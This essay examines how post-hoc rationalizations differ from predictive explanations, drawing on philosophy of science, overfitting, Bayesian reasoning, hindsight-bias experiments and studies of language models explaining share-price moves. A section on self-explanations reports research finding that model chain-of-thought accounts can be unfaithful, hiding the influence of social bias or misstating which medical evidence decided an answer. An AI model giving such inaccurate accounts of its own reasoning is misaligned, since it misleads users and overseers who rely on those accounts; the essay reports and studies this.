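# Post-hoc rationalization versus predictive explanation in model reasoning

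## What separates an explanation that fits from one that predicts

A post-hoc rationalization is an explanation that someone composes to fit an outcome after it is fixed, so a different outcome would have drawn a different explanation. A predictive explanation makes what happened more probable than it was without the explanation, given only what people knew beforehand. The two can read much the same. Philosophers of science were already arguing over the difference in the nineteenth century, and it matters more in practice now because large language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any event. These models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They write by making such predictions repeatedly, and developers train them further to answer questions and follow instructions.

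Suppose a company reports a higher profit than a year earlier and its shares fall 5% the next morning. An investor asks a language model why, and the model offers two explanations:

- Investors were digesting the results and reassessing the company's prospects in an uncertain market.
- The company earned $1.10 a share, analysts had on average expected $1.20, and shares tend to fall when profit comes in below what analysts expected.

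The sentence about investors reassessing prospects would have fit a 5% rise in the shares equally well. But a rise would have counted against the sentence about the missed forecast, and anyone who still held that explanation would have had to look for something that outweighed the shortfall.

In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Blowout Quarter Couldn't Lift Shares More Than 4% After Hours* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose about 4% on the evening of its results. Four days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares still fell 2.9%* (2026) reported a fall after the same results. Such falls are fairly common, and Wheatley (2026) described a similar one at HPE in *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast*. Strong revenue cannot explain both Nvidia's rise and its fall, since it preceded both. Expectations may be a better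 explanation. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) points out that earnings can be higher than a year earlier and still fall short of analysts' forecasts, and that a loss can beat a forecast of a worse loss.

People often fail to distinguish three properties of an explanation: its timing (when the explainer composed it), its dependence on the outcome (whether it would have changed if the outcome had been different), and its discriminating power (whether it favours what happened over what might have happened instead).

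### Timing

An accident report can be sound even though investigators write it after the accident. Suppose a train derails, and the investigators find an old fatigue crack in the broken wheel, a skipped inspection in the maintenance log, and similar cracks in other wheels of the same age. They would never have looked without the derailment, but the crack and the skipped inspection came before it, and anyone who had known of them then would have had good reason to expect trouble.

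The philosopher Colin Howson gave a simpler case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, repeating this 1,000 times. If 620 draws come up black, the natural hypothesis is that about 62% of the tickets are black. That hypothesis comes straight from the data it explains, yet by ordinary statistical standards the data support it very well, to within about three percentage points. This is partly because we already know how repeated draws behave and need the data only to estimate the proportion.

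An explanation can also come before the event and still predict nothing. If a commentator says the night before an earnings report that "the shares will react to the company's outlook", any movement in the share price would fit the statement. Even a definite forecast may be only a lucky guess. The economist John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that when a hypothesis is merely a guess, coming before the facts that support it "adds nothing whatever to its value". He thought hypotheses that come first tend to be better because the people who proposed them usually had some other grounds for doing so.

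Timing still matters, because an explainer who has seen the result can use it to shape the explanation. People who know how something turned out also tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the result can improve an explanation's apparent fit. They gave AI models news about companies in the S&P 500 share index from January to July 2026. Then they calculated how much of each stock's daily movement the models' readings could account for, after removing the movements of the market and the company's sector. For one commercial model, a reading of the day's news accounted for 0.82% of the variation. When the same model also saw the day's price move and explained it, the figure rose to 15.8%. Dehkordi and colleagues call this an attribution, not a forecast,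 because the model had already seen the price move. The explained moves didn't last any better than the unexplained ones and, if anything, reversed slightly more.

Whether an outcome could be in a language model's training data depends on the model's training cutoff, the date after which that data contains little or no text, rather than on the date of the conversation. If an earnings report came out before the cutoff, a model asked to forecast the share price may simply be recalling it. Removing names is a weak safeguard. When Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, dates and price moves from the news, commercial models still picked the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company was getting. Recognizing a company makes it possible for a model to recall how the shares moved, though it doesn't show that the model did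 so.

### Dependence on the outcome

In *The Market Has Its Own Agenda*, the investment writer Dick Davis says there is always both good and bad news about a stock. Davis imagines the good news listed in Column A and the bad news in Column B. Commentators explain a day's price rise with items from Column A and a day's fall with items from Column B. Davis makes an exception for surprising news, such as a profit below analysts' forecasts.

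News reports from December 2003, when American forces captured Saddam Hussein, illustrate the difference between an explanation that fits and one that predicts. Alpha Architect (2013), an investment firm's blog, retells an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. At 13:01 Bloomberg News reported a rise in US Treasury bonds and gave as the reason that the capture might not curb terrorism. By 13:31 the bonds had fallen, and the new reason was that the capture made risky assets more attractive. Fox News' *The Stock Market and Saddam Hussein* lists a wire service's headlines about shares over the same days. The service reported on Sunday evening that the capture looked likely to boost the market, on Monday morning that stocks had risen on the news, and at Monday's close that they had fallen sharply "despite" it. The Fox column treats this sequence as another example of the myth that news drives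 prices. But by writing "despite", the wire service kept its view that the capture was good for shares and acknowledged that the fall counted against it, whereas Bloomberg replaced its reason when prices changed.

A practical test is to keep everything known beforehand the same, change only the outcome, and see whether the explanation changes. In the share-price example, a model wasn't reasoning from the missed forecast if it would have left the forecast out and pointed to the company's sales growth had the shares gone up.

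Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* makes the underlying argument with an example of two sealed boxes up for auction, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" sells their services to the higher bidder, writes down the conclusion that this bidder's box holds the diamond, and then adds true observations that support it. The conclusion is evidence of who paid more, and good arguments added later can't make it evidence about the diamond. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs on both boxes and then writes down a probability, so different signs would have led to a different number. An explainer who starts from a known share-price move is in the arguer's position, because the move has already fixed the conclusion, as the winning bid did.

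An explanation can be good even if it changes with the outcome. Different draws from Howson's urn would rightly have led to a different hypothesis, because the rules of sampling determine in advance which hypothesis goes with which draws. Bloomberg had no comparable rule for choosing which effect of the capture to mention.

### Discriminating power

Each Bloomberg bulletin, read alone, favours one direction. For example, if investors want riskier assets, Treasury bonds should fall. The fault is that the newsroom's choice of reason depended on which way prices had moved. The remark about investors reassessing a company's prospects has the opposite fault. It would have been the same if the shares had risen, because it fits a rise and a fall equally well. An explanation therefore needs separate checks for whether it depended on the outcome and whether it favours one outcome over another.

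The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history, which he thought could be stretched to explain anything that happened. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky puts it more bluntly: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Probability theory makes the idea exact by comparing how likely the outcome is if the explanation is true with how likely it is if the explanation is false.

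Language models can fail here even when their task is to find causes. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model price moves that had already happened and had it pick the news article that best explained each one. The prices came from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so a price of 0.69 amounts to a 69% chance. When the price of a contract on a Bank of Japan interest rate rise went from 0.690 to 0.844, the model picked an earlier article reporting that the bank would consider the "pros and cons" of an increase. That news at least makes a rise in the price more likely than a fall. Another contract asked whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000, and the model attributed a drop from 0.320 to 0.225 to an article that reported Ethereum trading flat. It often cited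 the same article as the "cause" for other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen. The model had seen the outcome in both cases, so timing does not explain the difference in quality. However, these are two chosen examples and do not show how often each kind occurs.

A vague explanation can sometimes become testable if someone spells out what it implies. "It was already priced in" can explain almost any fall in a share price after good news. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) treats this as a measurable claim. If investors had already priced in the good news, the shares should have risen before or at publication, and if they did not, the explanation is wrong. The study found that price moves in the direction of the news came overwhelmingly before and at publication. The explanation is therefore often plausible, but each case has to be checked against the share's price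 history.

### Scoring a forecast

Asking a forecaster for probabilities in advance and scoring them is one way to test whether the forecaster can tell outcomes apart. The usual measure in this field is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

A forecaster might give an 80% chance that one company's shares will fall after its report and a 30% chance that another's will. If the first company's shares fall, that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the second company's shares rise, that forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The Brier score for the pair is the average, 0.065. Answering 50% for both would score 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the first forecast would score 0.64 if that company's shares rose instead.

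The score depends only on the probability. A forecaster who says 80% because profit fell short of expectations gets the same 0.04 as one who says it because of a dream. Crediting an explanation requires comparing forecasts made with it and without it. If learning of a shortfall moves a forecaster from 50% to 80% and the shares fall, the score improves from 0.25 to 0.04. Learning that investors will reassess the company's prospects should leave the forecaster at 50%. A single case proves very little, so the comparison has to cover many cases.

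### Explaining the world and explaining oneself

People ask models to explain their own answers as well as events such as a fall in a share price. Suppose a model reads an earnings report before the market opens, estimates an 80% chance that the share price will fall, and gives the missed forecast as its reason. That reason includes a claim about investors, that they push share prices down after a missed forecast, and a claim about the model, that the missed forecast led to its 80% estimate. Either claim can be true without the other. Missed forecasts may lower share prices even though the model based its estimate on the gloomy tone of the press release. Or the model may have relied on the missed forecast, as it said, when missed forecasts no longer affect share prices.

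Testing the claim about investors requires share prices from many later reports. Testing the claim about the model only requires changing the analysts' forecast in the text it reads, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its answer changes. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* uses this second kind of test. It holds a company's earnings fixed and changes the forecast so that a shortfall becomes a beat. Separately, it reverses the recent price trend and the tone of the commentary. The experiment uses no market outcomes, so a model that responds strongly to the shortfall could still be a poor forecaster.

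A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. Its faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the answer. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, and may have reached its answer in a different way from the one described, even though the text looks like a record of its thinking.

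For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the faithfulness of more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology.

| | Reasoning judged faithful | Reasoning judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the reasoning faithful for nearly half of the wrong answers and unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps. All four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Even so, the counts are a good reason not to use accuracy as a stand-in for faithfulness. Other researchers test faithfulness by whether explanations help predict the model's own behaviour. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026)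 tests whether self-explanations help an observer guess a model's other answers.

### Why it matters to people who use models

An investor who asks for a forecast needs to know how the price will move next. Dehkordi and colleagues tested three commercial models that read company news at 9:15 a.m., shortly before the stock market opened. The models' readings correlated weakly with the overnight price move, part of which had already happened, and not at all with the move between the open and the close. A scientist choosing between two experiments has a similar problem. A model that could explain either result once it was published may be of no use in predicting which one to expect.

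People who rely on a model's account of its own reasoning may trust it when they shouldn't. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points to studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found explanations that hid the influence of social bias on a model's answers. On medical questions, they found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model. A doctor who checks only the evidence such an explanation mentions could miss the evidence that decided the answer.

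## Why a successful prediction may count for more than a fit made afterwards

In philosophy, accommodation means building or adjusting a theory to fit evidence already in hand. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should make little of them.

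Scientists still disagree about whether new phenomena that a theory correctly predicted are better evidence for it than known phenomena that it explains. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, put the question to 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science. Among the natural scientists, 54.7% chose new phenomena, as did the same share of the philosophers. Only 36.4% of the social scientists did, and they more often answered that the two count the same.

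*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) describes an imaginary scientist who secretly runs an experiment, alters her theory to fit the result, announces the result as a prediction and then repeats the experiment in public. Most people would call this cheating. But if a fit made afterwards supports a theory just as well as a prediction does, her lie about the order of events has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

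In this debate, a prediction can concern facts that were already known. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that the point at which Mercury passes closest to the Sun slowly shifts. Many philosophers still count the shift as a prediction of general relativity, because Einstein does not seem to have used it to build the theory. Like most recent writers, Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts data as predicted only if the theorist did not design the theory to fit them. The date of the data matters only because nobody can design a theory around data that do not exist yet.

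### Whether accommodated evidence can support a theory at all

The strictest predictivists hold that evidence gives no support to a theory that someone built to fit it. The philosopher Ronald Giere's argument for this has four steps:

1. A scientist used certain known facts to construct a hypothesis.
2. The hypothesis was therefore bound to fit, and "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".
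3. Facts that had no chance of refuting a hypothesis cannot support it.
4. So the facts do not support the hypothesis.

Critics dispute the second step. Colin Howson, who devised the urn example, answered that the content of a finished hypothesis is fixed, so any given fact either contradicts it or does not. He argued that chance enters only through the experiment, which might have produced different facts.

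Deborah Mayo found an ambiguity in the same step. Suppose a teacher averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class average is 540. This method would have produced a hypothesis that fitted the scores, whatever they were. It does not follow that the hypothesis would have fitted even if it were false, because if the class average were not 540, the scores would not average 540. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and by that standard the teacher's hypothesis has passed the most severe test possible.

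Dellsén adds a case in which a hypothesis has correctly predicted a long series of results and a scientist then adjusts it to cover one more. Because the scientist designed the new version to fit all the results, on the strict view it has no support, while the less adequate old version keeps all of its support. Douglas and Magnus report that the strict view is no longer part of the debate.

### Whether the order of events matters

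Philosophers at the other extreme, including Keynes, think it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. Howson based an argument about probabilities on Keynes's point about the other grounds for theories that come first. Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow.

Suppose two theories, A and B, seem equally probable before an experiment. Theory A implies that the result will be 7. Theory B has a free parameter, a number the theory leaves open, and can yield any whole number from 1 to 10 depending on the parameter's setting. The experiment gives 7, and B's supporters choose the setting that yields 7. Both theories now fit the result perfectly, but B with that setting is a more specific claim than B alone, so it was less probable to begin with. If the ten settings were equally probable, it started with a tenth of A's probability. Since both A and the adjusted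 B imply the result, that ratio stays the same after the experiment, regardless of who proposed each theory or when.

Strong predictivism holds that a successful prediction is in itself worth more than a fit made afterwards, even if everything else about the theory and the evidence is the same. This view has a serious problem. Dellsén points out that standard accounts of justification appeal to such things as perception and coherence, and give no role to how someone came to think of a hypothesis. Most predictivists now defend the weaker claim that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, though they disagree about which one.

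### What a successful prediction may be a sign of

Patrick Maher argues that a successful prediction is a sign of a reliable method. He imagines one person who watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. A second person writes down all 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most of us would trust the second person's prediction of the 100th toss far more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 630 billion billion billion, so even someone who had thought that only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses should conclude that the second person can. Reciting known results requires no such ability, so the first person's prediction of the 100th toss is still no better than a guess.

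Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people's predictions of the next toss then seem about equally good, because anyone can see a pattern connecting the tosses. In Maher's version, the forecaster's success was the only sign of a pattern. Lange concluded that accommodation is suspect when it produces an arbitrary string of claims, where the truth of some gives no reason to believe the rest.

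Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If her theory fits data she did not design it to fit, this is evidence that she has good aim, meaning that her methods tend to lead to the truth. A fit she designed is no evidence of this, because the design already explains it. White thinks this holds even for well-informed scientists, who cannot be sure how reliable their own instruments and standards of evidence are. Eric Barnes argues that when a credible scientist endorses a theory without relying on observations of one of its consequences, colleagues can infer that the scientist has other reasons for endorsing it. If the consequence then proves true, those reasons gain support as well.

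Some members of the public reason similarly. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, told 101 people about a doctor who diagnosed a disease from a patient's symptoms and correctly predicted which three of 20 routine tests would be positive. A second doctor saw the same test results before diagnosing a different disease. When explaining which diagnosis was more likely, 29 participants favoured the doctor who predicted, often because the prediction suggested expertise. Another 13 favoured the doctor who waited for the results, and some of them suspected the first doctor of looking for confirmation. The other 59 had no preference, often because both doctors had the same evidence.

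Peter Lipton's explanation, which concerns the theory more than the theorist, is that a scientist who knows the answer a theory must give has a motive to fudge, that is, to make unnatural changes until the theory gives it. The phlogiston theory held that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. When a fudge is as obvious as this one, it makes no difference whether the theorist knew the result beforehand. Lipton replied that a theory's support is usually "translucent, not transparent", so scientists often miss a fudge and should treat a fit made afterwards as a warning. But Syrjänen (2022) observes in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that Lipton gave no way to measure fudging and no evidence that it misleads scientists in practice.

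For John Worrall, how much a fit counts depends on the structure of the theory. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only if there are other grounds for thinking that light is a wave. Worrall contrasts this with the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards in the sky. This motion follows naturally from Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun and periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could match it only by adding smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjusting them to fit.

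Schindler argues that Worrall treats two incompatible tests as one. The first is whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory, and the second is whether the theory has a free parameter that the evidence could set. History is irrelevant to the second test, but under the first, evidence that nobody had when the theory was built is the safest kind, because nobody could have used it.

### Overfitting

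Statistics has a more exact version of the worry about fudging. Data usually contain random error, and a curve that follows the data too closely also follows the error, which is called overfitting.

Suppose a plant grows 2 cm a week and a gardener measures its height every week, with a small error each time. The gardener fits a straight line and a fourth-degree polynomial to the first five measurements. The line has two adjustable numbers, its starting height and its slope. The polynomial, a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴, has five, so it can pass through any five such measurements exactly.

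| Week | Measured height (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Polynomial (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.14 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.11 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.08 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 8.05 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 10.02 | 10.2 |
| 6 (not used in fitting) | 11.9 | 11.99 | 21.3 |

The polynomial fits the first five weeks exactly but misses the sixth by 9.4 cm, while the line, which is slightly off every week, misses the sixth by 0.09 cm.

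Verbal explanations can overfit too. *Model Selection* gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it cycles through those three times fits perfectly, but anyone waiting for it would do better to assume it comes at about noon.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data from the same source. His method takes the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting curve gives to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If the gardener's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, the polynomial's perfect fit scores about 2.1 points more than the line's fit, but the polynomial loses 3 points for its three extra parameters, so the line wins by 0.9.

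Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use that risk to work out when prediction deserves extra credit. In their example, Penny fits a model to part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie fits a model to all of it. Which model is likely to do better on new data depends on what else the person judging them knows.

| What the judge knows | Model to prefer |
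|---|---|
| Penny and Annie proposed the same model | Neither |
| Both models, so the judge can calculate Akaike's score | The one with the higher score |
| Each fitted the data she had exactly | Penny's, because she could not overfit data she did not have |
| Both chose their models by Akaike's score | Annie's, because she used more data |
| Nothing about the models or how they were chosen | Penny's, because her success suggests that she did not overfit |

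On this view, accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. With a safeguard in place, using all the data is better.

Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, disputes the argument that Penny's accurate prediction is evidence that she balanced simplicity against fit. The argument relies on two likelihood inequalities, which are claims that one hypothesis makes something more probable than another does. Lee argues that there is no good reason to believe the second inequality, and without it the argument does not establish its conclusion.

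How much a successful prediction reveals also depends on the data. With five measurements of a plant, an overfitted curve predicts badly, so a good forecast is a useful sign that the modeller avoided overfitting. Overfitting matters much less in large samples. Syrjänen cites a calculation with 200 observations and five strong predictors in which it barely affects the result. A modeller who took no precautions against it there would predict about as well as one who took every precaution, so a good forecast would be very weak evidence that the modeller had taken any.

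Counting parameters is not a complete safeguard, because someone can cheat. The gardener could declare the polynomial's five numbers fixed and present it as a model with no adjustable parameters. It would then fit perfectly, incur no penalty and get the best score of all. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) discusses such models, which count as very simple only because someone built them after seeing the data. It proposes giving credit for simplicity only if there are independent reasons to consider the model. So a judge may still need to know where a model came from.

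### Evidence that is already certain

Accommodation raises a separate puzzle for anyone who measures support by probability. On the standard account, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that if the evidence E is already known, Bayes' theorem leaves the probability of a hypothesis H unchanged. P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so the right-hand side of the theorem reduces to P(H). It seems to follow that no known fact can support any theory, and that Mercury's orbit was no evidence for general relativity because astronomers had measured it decades earlier. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

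The same thing happens with the company whose shares fell 5%. The morning after, the probability that the shares fell is 1 whether or not a missed forecast contributed to the fall, and the same holds for any other explanation, good or bad.

Howson's solution was to use the probabilities people would have had if they had not known E. For the shares, that means asking how probable a fall was before trading opened. This is manageable when there are records of many similar reports. It is harder for a one-off event, because someone has to decide which other beliefs to set aside along with the outcome. Philosophers have written a great deal about how to do this.

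### The ratio for each explanation

Suppose the investor has records of 100 earnings reports by similar companies. These figures are invented.

| | Shares fell | Shares did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit missed the forecast | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Profit met or beat the forecast | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Without any explanation, the probability that shares fall after a report is 50%. Shares fell after 32 of the 40 reports with a missed forecast, or 80%, so a missed forecast multiplies the probability of a fall by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Statisticians more often use the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of an outcome when a hypothesis is true by its probability when the hypothesis is false. Shares fell after 18 of the 60 reports without a missed forecast, or 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. If either ratio is above one, the other is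 too.

The probabilities of falling and not falling have to add up to 100%. A forecast that raises the probability of a fall from 50% to 80% must therefore lower the probability of no fall from 50% to 20%. If the forecast misses, it has given the actual outcome only 0.4 times its original probability. For the same reason, no explanation can make every possible outcome more probable.

Another explanation is that investors were digesting the results and reassessing the company's prospects. Suppose they did this after 90 of the 100 reports, and the shares fell after 45 of those 90 and after 5 of the other 10. The probability of a fall is 50% whether or not investors did this, so the ratio is one. It is also one for a rise, so neither outcome supports the explanation.

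A high likelihood ratio can mislead if someone chose the explanation after seeing the outcome. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that there is always a rival hypothesis that fits best, namely that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". For example, a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten tosses. The hypothesis that the coin had to land in the observed sequence gives that sequence a probability of 1, so its likelihood ratio against a fair coin is 1,024. But each of the 1,024 possible sequences would have suggested its own hypothesis with the same ratio. Someone who suspected beforehand that the coin would follow a fixed sequence, but had no idea which, could have given the observed one a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A fair coin gives it the same probability, so the ratio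 for this broader suspicion is 1.

Suppose a commentator uses every detail of the morning to make a share price's fall of exactly 5% look inevitable. This account has the same defect. To judge it fairly, we would have to count all the other accounts the commentator could have given for other price moves.

### Explanations that would have come anyway

Hearing someone offer an explanation is separate evidence from the outcome and has its own ratio. Suppose an investor sees the shares fall but has not read the earnings report. In the table, 32 of the 50 falls followed a missed forecast, so the investor should put the chance of a miss at 64%. A commentator then announces that the company missed its forecast.

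If this commentator blames a missed forecast for every price move without opening the accounts, the announcement will come whether or not there was a shortfall. The ratio is 1 / 1, and the investor's estimate should stay at 64%. Suppose the commentator does read the accounts and, after a fall, announces a shortfall in 95% of the cases where there was one and 5% of the cases where there was not. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the investor's estimate should rise from 64% to about 97%.

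The careless commentator may still be right. A missed forecast makes a fall more likely no matter who mentions it or why, and an investor who confirms the shortfall in the accounts has a good explanation. The commentator's habit only makes that check necessary.

The argument also applies to a commentator who gives different reasons for different price moves but always has one. If the commentator would have found a fitting reason whatever the price did, finding one is no evidence that they understand share prices, just as reciting 99 known coin tosses is no evidence that someone can predict the next one.

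### When a judge can see how flexible the explainer was

Much of a prediction's value comes from limiting the explainer's freedom to choose a story that fits the result. If a judge can see directly how much freedom the explainer had, it matters less whether the explanation came before or after the result.

Mayo discusses a study that compared many experiences of infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. But a researcher who tests 50 unrelated pairs, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, has about a 92% chance of finding at least one significant correlation. Readers who know about all 50 tests can allow for this, even if the researcher chose a hypothesis only after seeing the data. If they see only the one published correlation, they would learn much more from a hypothesis named in advance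 than from one chosen afterwards.

Syrjänen thinks science is usually open enough for prediction to add little. In one example, a researcher reasons from established geology that some event makes earthquakes more likely, and then finds the correlation in worldwide records. Another researcher finds the correlation first, and then sees that established geology makes it plausible. The claim is simple and both researchers end up with the same theory and evidence, so it is hard to see why anyone should believe one more than the other.

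Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists never have complete information. Even Akaike's score depends on assumptions that may not hold for the data in question, and a successful prediction gives some reassurance when nobody is sure. Syrjänen answers that new data would reassure us anyway, because it adds to the data we have and was gathered independently. On that view, the fair comparison is between a theory that predicted the new data and one fitted to the old and new data together.

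Dellsén notes, however, that a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate or invent data that agree with it. Data that came before the hypothesis cannot have been faked to fit it. Where fraud is a real concern, accommodation can therefore be more reassuring than prediction.

Nobody can list all the reasons a commentator on share prices would have been willing to give, or those the commentator considered and dropped, whereas the gardener's polynomial has just five adjustable numbers. The most practical check is to ask for the explanation, and the price move it implies, before the market opens.

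## How knowing the outcome changes judgement, in people and in models

Howson's answer to the problem of old evidence was to use the probabilities people would have assigned if they had not known the result. This requires people to estimate what they would have thought without that knowledge, and experiments on hindsight bias since the 1970s show that they are bad at it.

### Fischhoff's experiments

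In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which students in Israel read about 150 words on an obscure war. The war began in November 1814, when the British in India launched a campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal, who had been raiding the frontier of Bengal. The passage included facts that favored each side. The Gurkas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains. The older British commanders were used to the plains, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

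One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying which of the four results had actually happened. Each group was told a different result, so three of them read something false. Every student then estimated the probability of all four results, given the passage. Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two clinical cases.

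Fischhoff compared students who had read that a result occurred with students who had read no result, making 24 comparisons across four results in each of six versions. In all 24, the students who had read the result gave it a higher probability on average. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8. Reading that a result had occurred roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for results that had seemed unlikely. False results also produced the increase, so it can't have come from students recognizing what really happened.

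Fischhoff also asked students how relevant each statement in the passage was to the result. Those who had read that the British won gave the remark about officers learning caution a high rating, while those who had read that the Gurkas won thought it rather irrelevant. Davis described something similar in stock market commentary, where the day's price move determines whether commentators cite good or bad news. The students were already selecting the evidence that an explanation would use, even though they were not writing one.

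In another experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students a result and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. On average, they still gave the result a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8 points. The result also still influenced how they saw the evidence. Those trying to ignore a British victory believed that they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without being told a result. Knowing a result raised these guesses by 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how the result has changed their judgement or cannot undo the change.

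He favoured the explanation that people immediately combine the result with everything else they know about the event, which feels to them like making sense of what happened. He also suggested that people may reason backwards from the result to the situation before it. Someone who solves a maze from the exit may never notice the wrong turnings that would mislead a person starting at the entrance.

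Fischhoff thought the bias could stop people from learning. A person whose forecast fails ought to ask what was wrong with the beliefs behind it. But if the result now seems to have been likely all along, the person isn't surprised and sees no reason to change those beliefs.

### Three kinds of hindsight bias

Most of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments compared people who knew the result with people who did not. In what psychologists call the hypothetical design, those who know the result have to answer as if they did not. In the memory design, the same people make an estimate, learn the outcome and then try to recall their estimate. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used a memory design in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. Students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they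 remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

In a 2012 review, the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided hindsight bias into three components:

- Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgement. An investor who gave a 50% chance that a company's shares would fall may recall having said 70%.
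- Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen, as when the investor says that the shares were bound to fall after results like those.
- Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it oneself.

Knowing an outcome can make it seem inevitable without making it seem foreseeable. An engineer might think that a derailment was inevitable because the wheel was cracked, and also that nobody could have foreseen it because nobody had looked at the wheel. Similarly, a written record of an investor's original forecast would correct their memory of it but might not change their feeling that the outcome was inevitable.

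### A replication and some remedies

Hindsight bias is one of the better established findings in psychology. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review identified more than 800 published articles on it, and researchers have found it in different age groups and cultures. They have also studied it in courts, hospitals, financial forecasting and accident investigations.

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) replicated the hindsight bias with 90 participants from social psychology courses. The participants read short scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and the hurricane becomes either stronger or weaker. Each participant judged one scenario first without the outcome and then with it, and another scenario in the opposite order. When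 the outcome was given, participants were told to answer as if they did not know it.

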